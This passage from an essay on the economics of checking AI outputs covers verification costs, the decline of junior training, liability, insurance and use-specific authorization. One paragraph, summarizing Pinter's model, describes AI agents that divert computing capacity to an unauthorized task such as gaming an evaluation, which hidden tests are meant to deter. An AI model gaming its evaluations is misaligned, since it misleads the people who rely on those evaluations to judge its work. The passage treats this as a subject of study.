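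Hiring a more experienced expert doesn't always make a check cheaper. If wages rise in proportion to experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much per hour. If that expert finishes the check in half the time, it still costs 1.4 times as much.

### Early adoption and competition

Catalini and colleagues use the model to explain why people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code. A person can check these in seconds, so checking takes almost no effort compared with the value of the output.

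This explanation is convincing for images and short code, but less so for chat. A reader can see in seconds that an answer is fluent and on topic, but often can't tell whether it is true. The man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide didn't discover the mistake for three months. People may also have adopted AI for code partly because automatic scoring in training had made it better at code. Adoption patterns alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

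Catalini and colleagues expect that as AI takes on longer tasks, companies will deploy it even where they can't afford to check its work, because those that wait lose business to competitors. A company that invests in checking pays the full cost, but others benefit from the tools and safety knowledge it creates. Customers also can't easily tell checked work from unchecked, so companies selling cheap unchecked work can drive careful ones out of the market.

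In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini compares the result to technical debt (the extra work that shortcuts in software create later), which will "come due" at some point.

But expensive checking can also discourage companies from using AI. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that when outputs are expensive to verify, cheaper assembly does less to encourage companies to build systems from different suppliers' AI components, because they have to be able to defend the results. This prediction is theoretical, but a law firm that must answer for every citation has an obvious reason to behave this way.

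*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes a model in which companies don't necessarily spend too little on verification. The AI agents in the model divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as gaming an evaluation. Companies can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes the unauthorized task less rewarding.

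If one company spends more on verification, its agents do more useful work. If every company does, production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable, so each company gains less than it expected. Companies therefore spend slightly too much on verification when the agents' misbehavior creates no shared risk. When there is a shared risk, they may spend too much or too little, but moving a little money from AI capacity to verification makes society better off. The result may not apply to a doctor who reviews AI drafts, because Pinter's verification changes what the agents do, whereas checking a finished output only determines whether it is used.

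### Where the model of two costs falls short

Catalini and colleagues assume their two cost curves instead of estimating them from data, so their conclusions depend heavily on their definitions. They define productive capacity as human work plus only the verified part of the agents' work. If agents do 100 units of work, people verify 60, and the agents are 90 percent aligned with what people want, then the 60 units count as productive and a tenth of the other 40, or 4 units, counts as harmful. The remaining 36 units count as neither.

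Much unchecked work is useful. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a company that uses 40 unchecked answers gets about 36 good ones. Whether using them unchecked is worthwhile depends on what the four bad ones cost. The claim that checking limits the economic gains from AI relies largely on treating the 36 good answers as worthless.

Another definition makes human checking a bottleneck almost automatically. Once a check becomes measurable, such as whether code passes a unit test, Catalini and colleagues classify it as execution. They count only the part that still needs human judgment as steering and verification. The distinction is sometimes useful. When Lean checks a proof about a program, for example, people still have to read the specification. But under this definition, better automatic checks never count as a larger capacity for human verification, however many errors they catch.

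Catalini and colleagues allow for AI that checks AI, which lowers the cost of verification. But they assume that AI drifts away from human intentions much faster with this kind of checking, because both systems have the same blind spots. These blind spots overlap only partly, though. In the earlier example with two strong judges, the second caught 40 of the 100 errors that the first missed.

The model's main measure of danger, the measurability gap, also has a flaw. It is the share of tasks that companies can automate minus the share that people can verify. Consider ten tasks:

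| | Verifiable | Not verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Automatable | 3 | 3 |
| Not automatable | 3 | 1 |

If six of ten tasks can be automated and six can be verified, the gap between the two counts is zero, even if three of the automatable tasks can't be verified. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is a net figure and that the risk comes from the automatable tasks nobody can afford to verify.

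They still use the gap to calculate how well AI stays aligned with human intentions in the long run:

alignment = *T* / (*T* + *η* × gap),

where *T* is the time people spend on oversight and *η* is how quickly AI drifts without it. With a gap of zero, alignment is a perfect 100 percent, although half of the automated tasks go unchecked.

They justify this by noting that the two measures become equal once AI can do everything. If all ten tasks were automatable, the gap would be four tenths, which is also the share that nobody can verify. But the gap could mislead comparisons between sectors today. A hospital has many tasks that its staff can check but AI can't do, such as dressing a wound, and these would offset the unchecked AI tasks in the calculation.

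Catalini and colleagues also predict that the gap will widen as AI improves. The best evidence so far from software doesn't show this. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, review work grew about as fast as the amount of code.

### Will there be enough experienced reviewers?

People usually learn to judge legal or medical work by doing it. If AI takes over the simple tasks that beginners learn from, there may be too few experts to check AI in the future. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simpler version of their model, experience changes each year by

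*T*<sub>m</sub> + *T*<sub>sim</sub> − *d* × *S*,

where *T*<sub>m</sub> is the share of time people spend on measurable work, *T*<sub>sim</sub> is the share they spend on simulated practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. In the long run, experience settles at (*T*<sub>m</sub> + *T*<sub>sim</sub>)/*d*.

Suppose experience fades by 10 percent a year and nobody does simulated practice. If the share of time people spend on measurable work falls from 40 percent to 10 percent, their long-run experience falls from 4 to 1. At the same wage, verification then costs four times as much. Spending 30 percent of their time on simulated practice would prevent this, but somebody would have to pay for that time even though it produces nothing to sell.

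*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models novices who have no savings, so they pay for training by working for experts at lower wages. If AI lets experts do more alone, they have less reason to accept this exchange, and novices may be unable to pay for training.

When experts correct AI outputs, developers can use the corrections to train models that may replace the experts in their other work. The same corrections can improve automatic checkers, which could reduce the need for expert reviewers too.

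The evidence that AI is already reducing junior work is mixed. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace work rather than assist with it.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) also cites studies that cast doubt on whether AI reduces junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and lower junior hiring weakens after accounting for working from home. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. Using data from 110 economies, Ando and colleagues found that job postings fell in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

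Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity on entry-level tasks. Some managers considered standardized tasks, such as maintaining data, while others considered tasks that required judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. They rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

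The average was 3.2 for standardized tasks and about half a point lower for complex ones. Managers also rated human review as slightly more important for complex tasks than for standardized ones, where it still scored 4.3 out of 5.

Before the experiment, Rost and Stephany had asked what managers expected AI to do to their hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level workers | Experienced workers |
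|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany predicted that firms would want more experienced workers, partly to oversee AI, but the average manager expected to hire fewer of them. Firms with falling revenue were more likely to expect cuts, so some managers may be attributing to AI cuts that the economy would have caused anyway.

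These answers are consistent with the missing junior loop, since managers were most willing to automate the simple tasks that beginners learn from. But the answers describe intentions, not hiring decisions. Even a fall in junior hiring wouldn't show that a shortage of reviewers is coming, because the number needed depends on how much each one can check. In Huang and colleagues' study of research reports, for instance, specialists caught far more errors with help from AI checkers.

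Beginners could learn by correcting AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a possible call center career that starts with answering calls, moves on to handling difficult cases and evaluating quality, and then to designing AI conversations and supervising operations. It leaves open whether companies will pay for such training.

Beginners may also be poorly prepared to correct AI, as the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were. Someone more experienced would have to check their corrections, at least at first.

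### Who pays when the output is wrong?

Laws and contracts help to determine what share of the loss a company bears, and therefore how much checking is worth to it.

| Arrangement | Who answers for an error | When it can prompt a check |
|---|---|---|
| Company liability | The company that runs the chatbot | If it expects customers to claim |
| Professional duty | The lawyer or doctor who signs | Before signing |
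| Product rules | The manufacturer or provider | Before sale, and during use if monitoring is required |
| Insurance | The insurer, in return for a premium | When the insurer sets its terms |

**Company liability** can make a business pay for its chatbot's mistakes, as Air Canada had to, but many customers won't pursue a small claim. Suppose a chatbot misstates a policy in 1 percent of conversations, each error costs the customer $650 on average, and a check would catch 80 percent of these errors. The check would prevent an average of $5.20 of harm per conversation. If only one wronged customer in 20 claimed the money, the check would save the company $0.26 per conversation.

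Large clients have more reason to complain. Fahn and Li report that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to give the government a partial refund for a 237-page report that contained apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that don't exist.

Professional duties make the person who approves the work responsible for it. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for invented citations. This is sensible when the professional can check quickly, as a lawyer can by looking up a case. It works less well for a doctor whose AI drafts save only seconds, because being responsible for the drafts gives the doctor a reason to check them but no extra time to do so.

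Product rules can require evidence before anyone uses a system. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices that contain AI. Its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions considers whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Checks after approval are much weaker. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 692 FDA-approved AI devices. The documents for only 62 of them (9 percent) included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

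The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, in areas such as employment, credit, education and law enforcement, to manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and monitor their systems after release. But an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, companies' reasons to check these systems have to come mostly from other laws, contracts and concern for their reputation.

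Some rules help people affected by a decision find errors themselves. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an application, so an applicant can notice a false one. New York City requires a recent bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. The audit may show that a tool disadvantages a group, but it doesn't give a rejected candidate a meaningful way to challenge the decision.

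**Insurance** can cover losses that would bankrupt a small company, but it can also weaken the incentive to check. In the earlier example with a $10,000 loss, the expected loss per output is $500 without the check and $100 with it. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the company can skip the check and save its $100 cost. Checking lowers the premium by $400 if the premium reflects the difference in expected loss. To set such a premium, the insurer needs to know how well the company checks, which requires records of errors and audits.

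Catalini and colleagues predict that AI companies will increasingly sell guaranteed outcomes, a business they call "liability-as-a-service". A vendor that has to pay for its own errors has a strong reason to find them. But only companies with enough money to cover large losses could credibly make such promises, so a few big firms might dominate the market.

### Authorizing AI for one use at a time

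Konrad and colleagues propose that institutions authorize AI for specific uses, based on evidence that others can check independently. A hospital might get permission to use a model to draft appointment letters but not to diagnose patients. They object to basing authorization mainly on an explanation of how a model works internally. They argue that societies let surgeons operate without understanding how their brains work, and rely on exams, supervision, malpractice law and the power to withdraw a license.

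They argue for separate authorization because AI performs unevenly across tasks, which a model's average score would not show. In one experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly.

Under the proposal, each use of AI gets a score of 0 or 1 on six questions:

- Domain: does actual use stay within the authorized purpose?
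- Verifier: can someone check the outputs?
- Monitoring: would anyone detect failures after release?
- Accountability: is a named person or organization responsible?
- Appeal: can the people affected get reasons and challenge a decision?
- Revocation: are there set conditions for withdrawing the system?

The lowest score decides. A diagnostic system with five ones and a zero for monitoring would average 0.83, but it would not get authorization.

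Konrad and colleagues also rated how well existing rules cover the six points in five areas. The ratings are their own judgments, not measurements.

| Area | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Appeal | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
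| Autonomous systems and infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

Every area has at least one low rating, so a strict rule could block a lot of existing AI. Konrad and colleagues accept this for medical devices, saying that a device without a monitoring plan would not be authorized. Judging by the FDA figures, about nine in ten approved devices could fail that requirement. Some of them presumably help patients, so withdrawing them would also do harm. Regulators could reduce that harm by giving manufacturers time to add monitoring.

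Another objection is that some uses have no good check. Konrad and colleagues reply that AI should not act alone in those cases, but could still support a named person who takes responsibility. That may not be enough, since this person can miss many errors, as the doctors who reviewed flawed AI drafts did. The proposal calls for data on evaluators' accuracy but sets no minimum share of errors that a check must catch, so a hospital with ineffective reviewers might still score 1.

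Critics could also say that nobody can enforce such rules for models that anyone can download. Konrad and colleagues would place the duty on whoever builds the model into a consequential service, such as a bank that uses it to assess loans. They concede that enforcement would be harder than for a model that only its developer runs.

General-purpose chatbots are difficult for the same reason. Konrad and colleagues argue that training a model for many purposes doesn't authorize it for all of them. Their principle works when a hospital or bank chooses the purpose and can limit the system to it. When someone asks a public chatbot what to eat instead of salt, no such institution stands between the developer and the user, so the developer would have to recognize the question as medical before applying the rules for medicine.
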